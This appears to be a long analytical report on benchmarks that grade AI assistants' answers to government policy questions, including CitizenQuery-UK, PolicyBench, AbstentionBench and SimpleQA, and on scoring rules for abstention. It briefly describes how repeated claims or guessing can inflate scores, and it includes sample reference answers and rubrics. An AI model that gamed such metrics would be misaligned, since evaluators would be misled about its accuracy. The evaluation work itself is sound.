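*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of grading by single facts. Min and colleagues asked models to write biographies and measured the share of their claims that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because biographies roughly fit these assumptions.

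A government page fits them less well. If one paragraph states that employees qualify and the next that contractors do not, a grader can find support for telling a contractor that they qualify or that they don't. To grade correctly, the judge model would have to work out which rules apply to the asker before checking any claims. Majithia and colleagues thought this would require a powerful model and create too many chances for error. They also decided against checking claims by web search, as a 2024 grading system called SAFE does, because GOV.UK is the authority on these questions and other sites may be wrong or out of date. They therefore compare each reply only with the expected answer.

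This makes the grading simple enough for a small, cheap judge model, Llama 3.1 8B. But Qwen still had to do the hard step when it wrote the references, and the team's method assumes it always got that step right. The short references also leave out most of what is on the page. If a reply mentions a true and useful rule from the page that the reference omits, the judge should mark it as unsupported.

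### From reply to score

First, a small classifier detects abstentions, which count towards the model's abstention rate and are not scored further. Llama 3.1 8B splits every other reply into single claims, as it has already done with the reference answer. It then marks each claim in the reply as supported if the reference contains that information.

Let K be the number of facts in the reference, C the number of claims in the reply, and S the number of claims that the judge marks as supported. The scores are:

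- Precision = S / C
- Recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Verbosity, written ΔK = C − K

Suppose the reference has 10 facts and the reply makes 12 claims, 8 of which the judge marks as supported. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. F1@K is 0.73, and ΔK is +2.

These formulas weight every fact equally and ignore the order in which the reply presents them. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that putting steps in the wrong order is an error even when each step is correct. Order matters for CitizenQuery-UK because most of its questions ask how to do something. According to one sample reference, a learner driver needs a driver number to book a theory test and gets the number after applying for a provisional licence. A reply that told the learner to book first and apply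 afterwards could still score well.

### Saying the same thing twice

For recall in this formula, the grader counts supported claims and divides by the number of facts, without checking that the claims cover different facts. In the parental leave example, the grader instead looked for each required fact in the reply.

The reference for the employee who did not give a length of service has two required facts. An assistant might reply, "Parental leave lasts 12 weeks. That means you can be away for up to twelve weeks." If the splitter keeps these as two claims, both have support, so S, C and K are all 2 and the reply gets an F1@K of 1.0. But the reply never mentions the 12 months' service, so a grader who looked for each fact would give it 0.67, the same as the one-sentence version.

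Repeating a correct statement can raise a model's F1@K score and never lowers it, although Majithia and colleagues chose the metric partly to stop models from gaining by repetition. Each extra supported claim adds one to both S and C, which raises precision or leaves it at 1. Recall also rises until it reaches its limit of 1.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could score more than 80% on precision while conveying almost nothing. The problem seems smaller in ordinary replies. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same team's duplicate filter to biographies, most scores changed by less than two percentage points. Those results concern precision, but duplicates can do more damage to this kind of recall, because a repeated fact can take the place of a missing condition.

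The method has this weakness because it comes from SAFE, which has no reference answer and so can't check which facts are missing. According to *FactReasoner* (2025), K was originally just the number of supported facts a reply needed for full recall. SAFE based K on the typical length of models' replies, which Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) criticise in *Beyond Precision* as a poor guide to what a good answer should contain. CitizenQuery-UK has a list of reference facts, so its grader could check them one by one. Jafari and colleagues do this in their own method, and give more weight to more important facts.

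### How can a reply with 16 extra claims score 0.87?

Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies contained on average 16.6 more claims than the references, yet they had the highest mean F1@K, at 0.87. These numbers are hard to reconcile if each reference fact matches only one claim. If a reference has 10 facts and a reply makes 27 claims, 10 of them supported, recall is perfect but precision is 10/27, or 0.37, so F1@K is only 0.54. An F1@K of 0.87 would require about 21 supported claims from a reference with only 10 facts.

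Longer references can't explain the gap. If each fact counts as one claim, a reply with 16.6 extra claims could score 0.87 only if the reference had about 57 facts, which is too many to fit in 500 characters.

Haiku's scores are too consistent for a few extremely long replies to be the main reason for its high average number of extra claims. The published median and spread imply that at least three quarters of its replies scored above 0.82. With 10 facts and one claim per fact, a reply can make at most four extra claims and still score that high. The remaining quarter would have to make more than 50 extra claims each, on average, to produce the overall figure.

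More likely, many claims drew on the same few facts, the judge accepted claims the reference did not support, or both. The team's checks do not show which. Their reviewers found that the splitter rarely produced overlapping claims, which is evidence against repetition. Yet the team says the longest replies, such as Haiku's, contained "repeated or loosely related information", and a strict judge would have rejected the loosely related part. The reviewers saw only "minor variance" between the judge's decisions and their own, but the team gives no error rate. Counting how many reference facts each reply covered would show how much of the score came from repetition.

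Haiku did much worse in a test where long replies can't help. Liu and colleagues had ten models choose exactly the right options from a list of eight, and Haiku came last with 45%, while the best model got 78%. The two results don't contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues' questions concerned other countries and the models could search the web. Haiku's lower score is still a good reason not to interpret an F1@K of 0.87 as "87% correct".

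### Results for 11 models

All the models in CitizenQuery-UK answered from what they had learned in training, without retrieval or access to the GOV.UK pages. Each model was tested twice, once with only basic instructions and once with three sample questions and answers.

| Model | Abstained | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Extra claims (ΔK) | Mean F1@K with samples | Extra claims with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
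| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.86 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 | 0.86 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.0 | 0.78 | 15.1 |
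| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.22% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 11.8 | 0.75 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.60% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.40% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 8.5 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.37% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 7.5 |

The first four columns of figures come from the test without samples. The four ChatGPT models answered 500 questions each, and the others answered 7,355 each. With 500 questions, chance can move a mean by about 0.03 either way, so the table does not show which ChatGPT model is best. Llama 3.1 8B may have an unfair advantage because it also judged the answers.

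The ranking depends on which average is used. Haiku has the highest mean, but ChatGPT o3 has the highest median. A typical reply from o3 scored better than one from Haiku, but o3 also had more very low scores. Majithia and colleagues consider such low scores a serious obstacle to trust, because users can't predict which replies will be bad. Some of the replies were certainly wrong. The Open Data Institute's announcement cites Llama 3.1 8B telling someone that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which it does not. But a reply can also score badly because the reference is wrong. If several good models score near zero on the same question, someone should check the reference first.

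Sample answers made six models less wordy but, unexpectedly, lowered the scores of five of them. The Open Data Institute concluded that models become less accurate when they have to be concise, because they do not prioritise government information over other sources. The scores don't establish this, because a shorter reply contains fewer supported claims, so its recall can fall even if everything in it is true. Precision would show whether the replies became less accurate, but the team reported only the combined score. *OpenGovCorpus*, a 2025 workshop version of the project by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, used different grading methods and found that examples strongly improved scores.

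### Almost no abstentions, in a test that rarely calls for them

Without samples, the models abstained on 0% to 1.4% of questions. In its summary of the findings, the Open Data Institute concludes that AI "is not brave enough to say 'I don't know.'" The classifier wrongly labels about one valid answer in 150 (0.67%) as an abstention, so only Kimi-K2's rate is clearly above that error rate.

The test gives limited support for this. Qwen wrote each question from a page that was supposed to answer it, with instructions to ask only about "definite information", so a well-informed model would have almost no reason to abstain. But the models had no access to the pages, and some of their replies were wrong, so they should probably have abstained more often. To find out whether an assistant declines when its documents contain no answer, a tester has to include questions that the documents don't answer,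 as a team in Singapore did.

The abstention rate also excludes milder expressions of doubt. The team counted a reply as an ordinary answer even if it included a warning or advised the person to consult an expert, because GOV.UK itself often includes such advice. This is sensible, but it means that a low abstention rate does not show that models failed to express uncertainty. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence of "a recurring failure to signal what the model did not know".

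### When the right answer is "ask the council" or "no such grant"

The team adjusted the instructions to Qwen so that the reference answers would not send people to other authorities unnecessarily. They wanted references they could use to check facts, and "contact your council" contains very little to check. If the page answers the question, a reference that sends the person elsewhere is an unneeded abstention, and removing it improves the test.

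Some pages, though, do refer the reader elsewhere. One sample question asks how to find out whether a council in Wales provides pest control, and the correct reference answer is to contact the council. The adjustment did not remove this referral, but nobody has reported how many other justified referrals it removed. Removing them also affects how replies are scored. If a reply matches all 10 facts in a reference and adds a useful referral that the reference lacks, its F1@K falls from 1.0 to 0.95. The Open Data Institute argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" and that people should know whom to ask, but its scoring does not reward replies for withholding bad advice or for telling people whom to ask.

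Replies that ask for missing information have a similar problem. The Open Data Institute fairly criticises Qwen3 32B for giving a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the correct return and date. But asking would not have raised the model's F1@K score, because a question is not a claim.

The treatment of false assumptions is harder to defend. The classifier comes from Do-Not-Answer, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. One of its categories covers replies that point out a mistaken assumption in the question "without answering it", and Majithia and colleagues count these as abstentions. They measure abstention separately because declining can protect people from bad advice, but a model that declines too often is useless. They do not explain why correcting an assumption should count as declining.

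Some questions rest on a false assumption, and the right answer is to correct it. For example, Qwen3 32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. If she had asked, "How do I claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland?", the correct reply would be that Scotland does not have this grant. The classifier could label that reply as an abstention and exclude it from the accuracy score, while a reply with invented instructions for claiming would go on to the judge. So few replies were labelled as abstentions that this can hardly have changed the published averages, but it would matter much more in a test with many false assumptions, such as the £25,000 savings allowance that Which? used.

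### Updating 22,066 answers

Majithia and colleagues expected their reference answers to become outdated almost as soon as they released them. Their paper is dated 5 February 2026. Four days earlier, the cost of incorporating a company had changed to £100 online and £124 by post, according to a government blog post that Broome (2026) quotes in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*. Any reference answer that Qwen had written from an earlier version of the fees page would already have been wrong when the paper came out.

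The team is developing a program that will periodically update the set by recording only what has changed. Each pair includes its source page's address and its creation date, so the team can find the answers that a changed page affects. A model will presumably write the new answers too, so people will need to check each update.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact took the opposite approach, with a set small enough for people to maintain. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the replies by hand against their own benchmark answers. They found chatbots presenting old figures as current and applying one UK nation's rules to all four. People can review every reference answer in a set this small whenever a rule changes, but the results provide little evidence about the thousands of subjects it leaves out.

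## Singapore's test of whether assistants decline when the documents lack the answer

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a test in which the correct reply is always to decline, unlike in CitizenQuery-UK. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) describe a program called KnowOrNot that takes a question the documents answer, removes the answer from what the model receives, and checks whether the model declines. They used it to make PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions about Singapore's rules on immigration, the Central Provident Fund (a compulsory retirement savings scheme), national health insurance and driving.

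### Removing one answer at a time

Foo and colleagues used a language model to write the health insurance and driving questions. The model first split each document into single facts, then wrote one question and one short answer from each fact alone. The other 247 questions came directly from lists of frequently asked questions that the immigration and provident fund agencies had published. A filter then dropped questions that were too close to others in wording or meaning.

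The remaining question-and-answer pairs become the knowledge base. To test a question, the program removes that question's pair and gives the model material from the others. No other pair should contain the answer, so the correct reply is to decline. The program then puts the pair back and moves on to the next one. Nobody has to write reference answers, because declining is correct for all 331 questions.

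Foo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with three instructions. The basic one was to cite a fact from the material, or to say "no citation" if none was relevant. The conservative one was to rely strictly on the material and otherwise say "I don't know". The third presented the facts as somebody's opinions and asked what that person would say, a technique from earlier research on keeping models close to a text.

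They also varied how many of the other pairs the model received: none, all, or five. The program chose the five either by finding the pairs closest in meaning to the question, or by having a model invent three answers and finding the pairs closest to those.

A judge model, GPT-4.1, first classified each reply as an abstention or not. It then compared the other replies with the original answers and put each in one of three tiers. The top two tiers were acceptable, and the lowest was for replies with factual errors or serious omissions, such as a missing deadline or eligibility condition.

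Two people labelled a sample of replies to check the judge. Its decisions differed from theirs on 4 of 338 replies for abstention and 28 of 206 for accuracy. On accuracy, it failed 12 answers that the people had accepted and passed 16 that they had rejected. These errors nearly cancel out in the totals, as in the IRS test calls. Foo and colleagues had used human labels to improve the judge's instructions, so agreement on new replies may be somewhat lower.

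### Results for GPT-4o and later models

| Instruction | Material the model received | Declined | Acceptable, when it answered | Unacceptable answers, out of 331 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 2% | 24% | 247 |
| Basic | All other pairs | 27% | 26% | 179 |
| Basic | Five closest to the question | 40% | 30% | 139 |
| Basic | Five closest to invented answers | 39% | 23% | 156 |
| Conservative | All other pairs | 49% | 25% | 126 |
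| Conservative | Five closest to the question | 61% | 33% | 87 |
| Conservative | Five closest to invented answers | 60% | 27% | 96 |
| Opinion | All other pairs | 32% | 28% | 162 |
| Opinion | Five closest to the question | 38% | 26% | 151 |
| Opinion | Five closest to invented answers | 39% | 25% | 151 |

Even in the best case, GPT-4o gave unacceptable answers to 87 questions, about a quarter of the set, when told to say "I don't know". The results under the basic instruction are harder to call failures, because that instruction did not forbid answering from memory.

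The model declined less often when it received all the other pairs than when it received five, possibly because a larger collection contains more facts that look relevant.

The conservative instruction made the model decline more often without making it much better at choosing when to decline. If it had declined mainly on the questions it was most likely to get wrong, its remaining answers should have been far more accurate. But their accuracy stayed between 23% and 33%.

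Results for single subjects are less reliable. Foo and colleagues report that accuracy was highest for health insurance, at 50%, but in that test the model answered only eight of the 29 health insurance questions and declined the rest. Four correct answers out of eight are weak evidence for their suggestion that a model that answers such specialised questions is likely to be right.

GovTech has since tested newer models with the conservative instruction. Its public leaderboard, *Responsible AI Bench*, covered 79 models in August 2026. Their average score was 58%, and the listed scores ranged from 24% to 70%. The average was also 58% in June, when GovTech had tested 68 models.

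This score is not the share of questions that a model declined. An earlier version of the page, GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, listed the abstention rate and the accuracy of the remaining answers for each of two retrieval methods, followed by an average. If the current score is the plain average of those four numbers, GPT-4o's 2025 results come to 40%, so the typical model has improved considerably.

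This kind of average can hide large differences, though. A model that declines 90% of questions and answers 26% of the rest correctly scores 58%. A model that declines 60% and answers 56% of the rest correctly gets the same score. But the first gives bad answers to about 7% of all questions, and the second to about 18%.

### A test with no answerable questions

PolicyBench removes the answer to every question, so an assistant that always said "I don't know" would have a perfect abstention rate. The test therefore can't measure how often an assistant declines questions it could have answered.

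Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, show that strict instructions to decline can make an assistant answer far fewer questions correctly. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, generates unanswerable requests for any knowledge base, and they ran it alongside ordinary questions. On one set of hard questions, an assistant built on GPT-4 answered 49% correctly and responded acceptably to 62% of the unanswerable requests. A strict instruction to use only the retrieved text and otherwise reject the question raised acceptable responses to 88%, but correct answers fell to 16%.

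A longer instruction did nearly as well on the unanswerable requests, at 86%, and kept correct answers at 44%. It described each kind of faulty question and how to handle it, such as by asking for clarification if the person had left out something crucial.

KnowOrNot could measure the same trade-off by testing each question twice, once with its question-answer pair in the knowledge base and once without. A good assistant would answer the first time and decline the second. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tests abstention together with skills such as reasoning over long documents and reading tables.

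### Can the other passages give the answer away?

The filter removes pairs that resemble each other, but two facts can look different and still imply the same thing. Suppose one pair states that a permit lasts two years, and another that a permit issued in March 2025 expires in March 2027. If the program takes out the first, a model can still work out the answer from the second. The conservative instruction allows this, since it lets the model combine directly related facts, but the test would count the answer as a failure to decline.

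In PolicyBench, the other pairs probably didn't often imply the missing answer. If they had, GPT-4o should have given more acceptable answers when it received them. Instead, under the basic instruction, it gave 78 with no material and 64 with all the other pairs. On immigration the number rose slightly, from 21 to 25, even though the model answered 30 fewer questions, so the other pairs may have implied a few answers there. Somebody could check by reading the other pairs for each question the model got right, which would mean only 43 answers in the conservative test with five pairs.

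### Is a true answer from memory a failure?

Foo and colleagues illustrate their labelling tool with a question about which Apollo mission lasted longest. The model correctly answers Apollo 17, but under the test's rules it should have declined, because the five facts supplied do not contain the answer.

One reason to fail such a reply is that people use a retrieval-grounded assistant to get answers from official documents. If the documents do not contain the answer, neither the person nor the agency can trace its source. GPT-4o's memory was also unreliable, as it gave acceptable answers to only 24% of the questions without any material. Rules also change, so an answer the model remembers correctly today may be wrong next year.

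An agency also can't easily filter out the bad answers afterwards. Foo and colleagues had Google's Gemini check the replies using web search, without access to the reference answers, since a live service wouldn't have them. Gemini labelled 59% of the unacceptable answers as factual.

The argument for passing the reply is that it gave the person a true answer. TIGTA's auditors faced the same choice when untrained tax staff answered 15 questions correctly instead of referring them. The downside of a strict rule varies by subject, as the PolicyBench results for driving and immigration show.

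| Subject and test | Declined | Acceptable answers | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, from memory | 0 | 28 | 27 |
| Driving, conservative, five closest pairs | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Immigration, from memory | 1 | 21 | 113 |
| Immigration, conservative, five closest pairs | 78 | 19 | 38 |

The stricter set-up avoided 21 bad answers on driving but lost 25 good ones. On immigration, it avoided 75 bad answers and lost only two good ones. I would not want an assistant to rely on memory of this quality for immigration, or for most rules about money or legal status, and a test should count answers from memory on these topics as failures.

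 On driving, the case for a strict rule is weaker, at least for GPT-4o.

Testers who record refusals, true but unsupported answers, and wrong answers separately don't have to decide in advance whether a true but unsupported answer is acceptable. Foo and colleagues' two-stage grading already makes this possible. They discourage answers from memory because nobody knows where the model's knowledge ends, but they still report how often those answers were right.

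### Five reasons a policy question may have no full answer

PolicyBench covers only questions that ask for information missing from the documents. A policy question can lack a full answer for at least four other reasons, and each needs a different reference answer. The examples below use the invented employer's handbook, which gives employees 12 weeks of parental leave after 12 months of service.

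| Reason | Question | The reference should | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents are silent | Can I split the leave into separate weeks? | Abstain and refer | The handbook does not say whether you can split the leave. Please ask the personnel office. |
| The person has not given a needed fact | Can I take parental leave? | Ask, or answer conditionally | Have you completed 12 months' service? If so, you can take 12 weeks. |
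| The documents conflict, or one may be out of date | How long is parental leave? (An undated staff web page says 10 weeks.) | State both | The handbook in force since 1 January 2026 says 12 weeks, but an undated web page says 10. Please ask the personnel office which is right. |
| The premise is false | How do I book my 16 weeks? | Correct it | The handbook gives 12 weeks, not 16. Send your request to the personnel office. |
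| Only an official can decide | Will you waive the 12-month rule for me? | Give the rule and refer | The handbook requires 12 months' service. Only the employer can decide to make an exception, so please ask the personnel office. |

Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey of abstention research, *Know Your Limits*, includes conflicting information among the reasons to abstain. For policy questions, stating both versions is more useful, because the employee learns what the disagreement is and can show both documents to the personnel office. If the web page had a date showing that the handbook had replaced it, the reference should give only the handbook's figure.

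A question the documents don't answer also differs from a decision that belongs to an official. If a handbook lacks an answer, the employer can add one, and the reference then has to change. But no addition to the handbook would let an assistant predict whether the employer will make an exception.

### Missing facts are harder than missing documents

Peng and colleagues sort unanswerable requests into six kinds. Three match reasons in the table: the documents lack the answer, the request omits a needed fact, or the request rests on a false premise. The other three are nonsensical requests, requests for a format the assistant can't handle, such as a photo, and requests that could cause harm.

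They generated 100 requests of each kind for each of several collections of Wikipedia articles. On two of these collections, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% and 85% of the requests that the documents could not answer, but to only 17% and 45% of those that omitted a needed fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on both kinds but showed a similar gap, responding acceptably to 95% and 97% of the first kind and 30% and 70% of the second.

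Some of the gap may come from the grading. Under Peng and colleagues' written criteria, a plain refusal passes when a fact is missing, but their instructions to the judge include an example in which "I don't know" fails because the model should have asked for clarification. The stricter version makes more sense for policy questions, because an employee who forgot to mention their length of service can easily supply it if the assistant asks.

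A high score on PolicyBench is therefore little evidence that an assistant will notice when a question leaves out a fact needed to answer it. Policy questions often leave out such facts, as most of those in the 1989 tax survey did.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. Its six categories include missing facts, false premises and events after the model's training. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Neither these categories nor those of Peng and colleagues specifically cover conflicting official documents or decisions reserved for an official, so anyone writing a policy test has to add such questions.

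Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, and a version about 50 times larger abstained on 68%. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate from 66% to 46% in one model and from 71% to 43% in another, although both became more accurate on answerable questions. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers don't reflect this.

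These results come from models that are now well over a year old, and the pattern had exceptions even among them. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, about as often as most of the ordinary models. An instruction describing when to abstain also raised abstention rates, which fits what Peng and colleagues found with their longer instruction.

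### A model reference for a silent document

None of these tests checks whether a referral would help the person. KnowOrNot's judge counts sending someone to the wrong agency as a serious error, but only in replies it has not already classed as abstentions. So if an assistant says "I don't know, ask the tax office" about a question that belongs to the immigration authority, the reply can count as a correct abstention.

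Suppose an employee with two years' service asks the invented employer's assistant, "Is my parental leave paid?" The handbook does not mention pay. A good reference answer would be:

> The handbook does not say whether parental leave is paid. You can take 12 weeks with two years' service. Before you book, it's worth asking the personnel office whether the leave is paid and, if so, at what rate and for how many weeks.

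The rubric for this reference has four criteria, and a reply has to meet all of them.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| States what is missing, without guessing | The handbook does not say whether the leave is paid | "It is unpaid"; "It is usually unpaid" |
| Keeps what can safely be said | The employee can take 12 weeks | "I can't help with that" |
| Names the right office | The personnel office | "The relevant department"; Acas, which advises on the law and not on this employer's scheme |
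| Says what to ask | Whether the leave is paid, and on what terms | "Contact them for more information" |

A statement is safe to keep if it stays true whatever the answer to the open question is. For example, the employee can take 12 weeks whether or not the leave is paid. The words "before you book" matter because someone who reads only about the 12 weeks might commit to time off they can't afford.

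The referral needs a source, as the facts do. The handbook lists the personnel office as the place to send leave requests, but not as the place to ask about pay. The author should confirm with the employer that the office answers pay questions and record the date, since offices move and their duties change.

### Telling an abstention from a hedged answer

Many graders would have trouble with the reply "The handbook does not say, but parental leave is usually unpaid," because it begins as an abstention and ends with a guess that the employee may act on. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention.

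The table shows how three sets of grading instructions, applied literally, would treat four replies to the employee's question. A judge model might apply them differently.

| Reply | KnowOrNot: an abstention? | AbstentionBench: an abstention? | UAEval4RAG: acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The handbook does not say, but parental leave is usually unpaid." | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
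| "Your leave is unpaid." | No | No | No |
| The model reference above | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The guess and the model reference get the same result under KnowOrNot, AbstentionBench and UAEval4RAG. KnowOrNot's instructions are unclear about both, because they count a statement that the information is missing as an abstention but exclude any reply that tries to answer. AbstentionBench counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions, and UAEval4RAG accepts any reply that points out the gap in the documents.

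Peng and colleagues include a similar example. Someone asks for a television character's full name and address, and the reply gives the name but says the address is not available. The researchers label this as unanswered, so the correct half of the reply gets no credit on that measure.

The definition also affects how reliable a judge appears. AbstentionBench's judge agreed with human labels on 88% of replies, compared with nearly 99% for KnowOrNot's. KnowOrNot's judge had an easier task because the instructions gave the tested model fixed phrases for declining, such as "I don't know". The judge may agree with humans less often when an assistant writes helpful partial answers in its own words.

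A grader can avoid the problem by checking the four criteria in the rubric instead of whether the reply abstains. The guess fails the first criterion because it makes a claim about pay that the handbook does not support. "I don't know" also fails, because it leaves out the 12 weeks and doesn't tell the employee whom to ask.

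## What a wrong answer costs, and how to score a declined one

"I don't know" and a wrong guess about pay both fail the rubric for the parental leave question. But an employee who hears "I don't know" will probably ask someone else, while one who hears a wrong guess may act on it. A tester who wants to penalize wrong answers more than declined ones has to decide how much more, which depends partly on what people do with wrong answers.

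*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP (formerly food stamps), the US food benefit that the federal government funds and the states run. They also cover many other programmes, so they often get questions they can't answer confidently.

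### How the trial worked

Gosciak and colleagues based their questions on mistakes that SNAP offices had made. Federal quality control data record the errors found in a sample of cases, and the researchers selected common errors from 2017 to 2022 that were the agency's fault, such as miscounted wages and misapplied deductions. They had GPT-4 write five multiple-choice questions for each combination of topic and error. Quality control auditors from two states revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each correct answer. This produced 770 questions about SNAP in California, each with four or five options.

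Every question came with a card describing the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The correct answer was yes for a client aged 60 or over, and no for a younger client without a disability.

Each caseworker answered 45 questions from a pool of 89. Thirty-one worked without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected these suggestions from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini beforehand. With the auditors' help, they had picked the most helpful right suggestion for each question and the most plausible wrong one, if there was one. This let them set how often each caseworker's suggestions were right, from 53% to 100% of the time, so the results remain useful as models improve.

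Caseworkers without help got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those given the least accurate suggestions (53% to 73% of the suggestions were right) scored 8 percentage points higher than caseworkers without help, and those given the most accurate suggestions (96% to 100% right) scored 27 points higher.

Caseworkers got most of the benefit before the suggestions were nearly perfect. Those whose suggestions were 80% to 93% right already scored 24 points higher than those without help. Above that level, caseworkers left many correct suggestions unused. They also could not tell how accurate their chatbot was, as the correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04.

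### When the suggestion was wrong

The models had produced usable wrong suggestions for 35 of the 89 questions. For these, Gosciak and colleagues could compare caseworkers who saw a right suggestion, a wrong one or none.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
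| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without them. Accuracy on these questions fell by 60% among all participants and 70% among those who passed a check for careful reading, a drop Gosciak and colleagues describe as about two thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers given a wrong suggestion did worse than if they had guessed at random, so many of them must have followed it.

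Questions whose answer depended on the client's details were harder. Caseworkers without help got 33% of these right, compared with 51% of the others. When they saw a wrong suggestion, they got only 7% of these right. Only four questions depended on the client's details, but the result is consistent with ConditionalQA, where both people and models had trouble with conditional answers.

### Multiple choice and open answers

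People don't give a chatbot four options to choose from, so the researchers checked how much the format mattered. They gave the 89 questions, with and without the options, to a chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. It got 85% right with the options and 76% without them, a difference of about eight questions. In many of the failures, the chatbot wrote about minor details and never answered the question.

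The 76% may still be too high. GPT-4o graded each open reply by picking the option that most resembled it, and a researcher checked the choice. A reply that matched the right option but added a false statement could pass. The format also didn't let the chatbot or the caseworkers decline, so a caseworker who didn't know the answer still had to pick an option.

### Scoring rules that leave room for "I don't know"

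Plain accuracy is the share of all questions a system answers correctly. It gives a declined question the same zero as a wrong answer, so a system can only gain by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

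Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, separate wrong answers from declined ones. They grade each reply to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the question is which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, a reply that gives the right name but adds that another player may have scored too is graded incorrect, even though it is hedged. "I don't know" is graded not attempted, and so is a reply telling the person to search the internet, so a useless referral gets the same grade as a good one would.

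Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, which averages the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

This score still rewards a lot of guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A system that scores 0.38 gains from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right, and weaker systems gain from even less likely guesses. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, kept the F-score. It also reports that repeated gradings of the same reply sometimes disagreed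 about whether it was an attempt.

*CRAG* (2024), a test for retrieval-grounded assistants, penalizes incorrect answers. A perfect answer scores 1, a useful answer with minor errors 0.5, a missing answer 0 and an incorrect one −1. Its weakness for policy questions is that it counts a request for clarification as a missing answer. To pass, an adviser on the 1989 tax helpline had to ask for missing facts, but an assistant that did so under *CRAG* would score 0.

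The penalty for wrong answers can change which system scores higher. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o scores higher on both accuracy and F-score (38.4 against 35.0). But if a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and a declined answer scores zero, GPT-4o gets −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude gets −7.2.

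### Why a penalty of t/(1−t) sets the threshold at t

CRAG's penalty of 1 is only one possible choice. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, calculating the penalty from it, and stating both in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

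The formula comes from comparing the expected score for answering with the score of zero for declining. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong answer.

- Expected score for answering: p × 1 − (1 − p) × L
- Answering beats declining if p > (1 − p) × L
- Rearranged: p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold, L / (1 + L), equals t when L = t / (1 − t).

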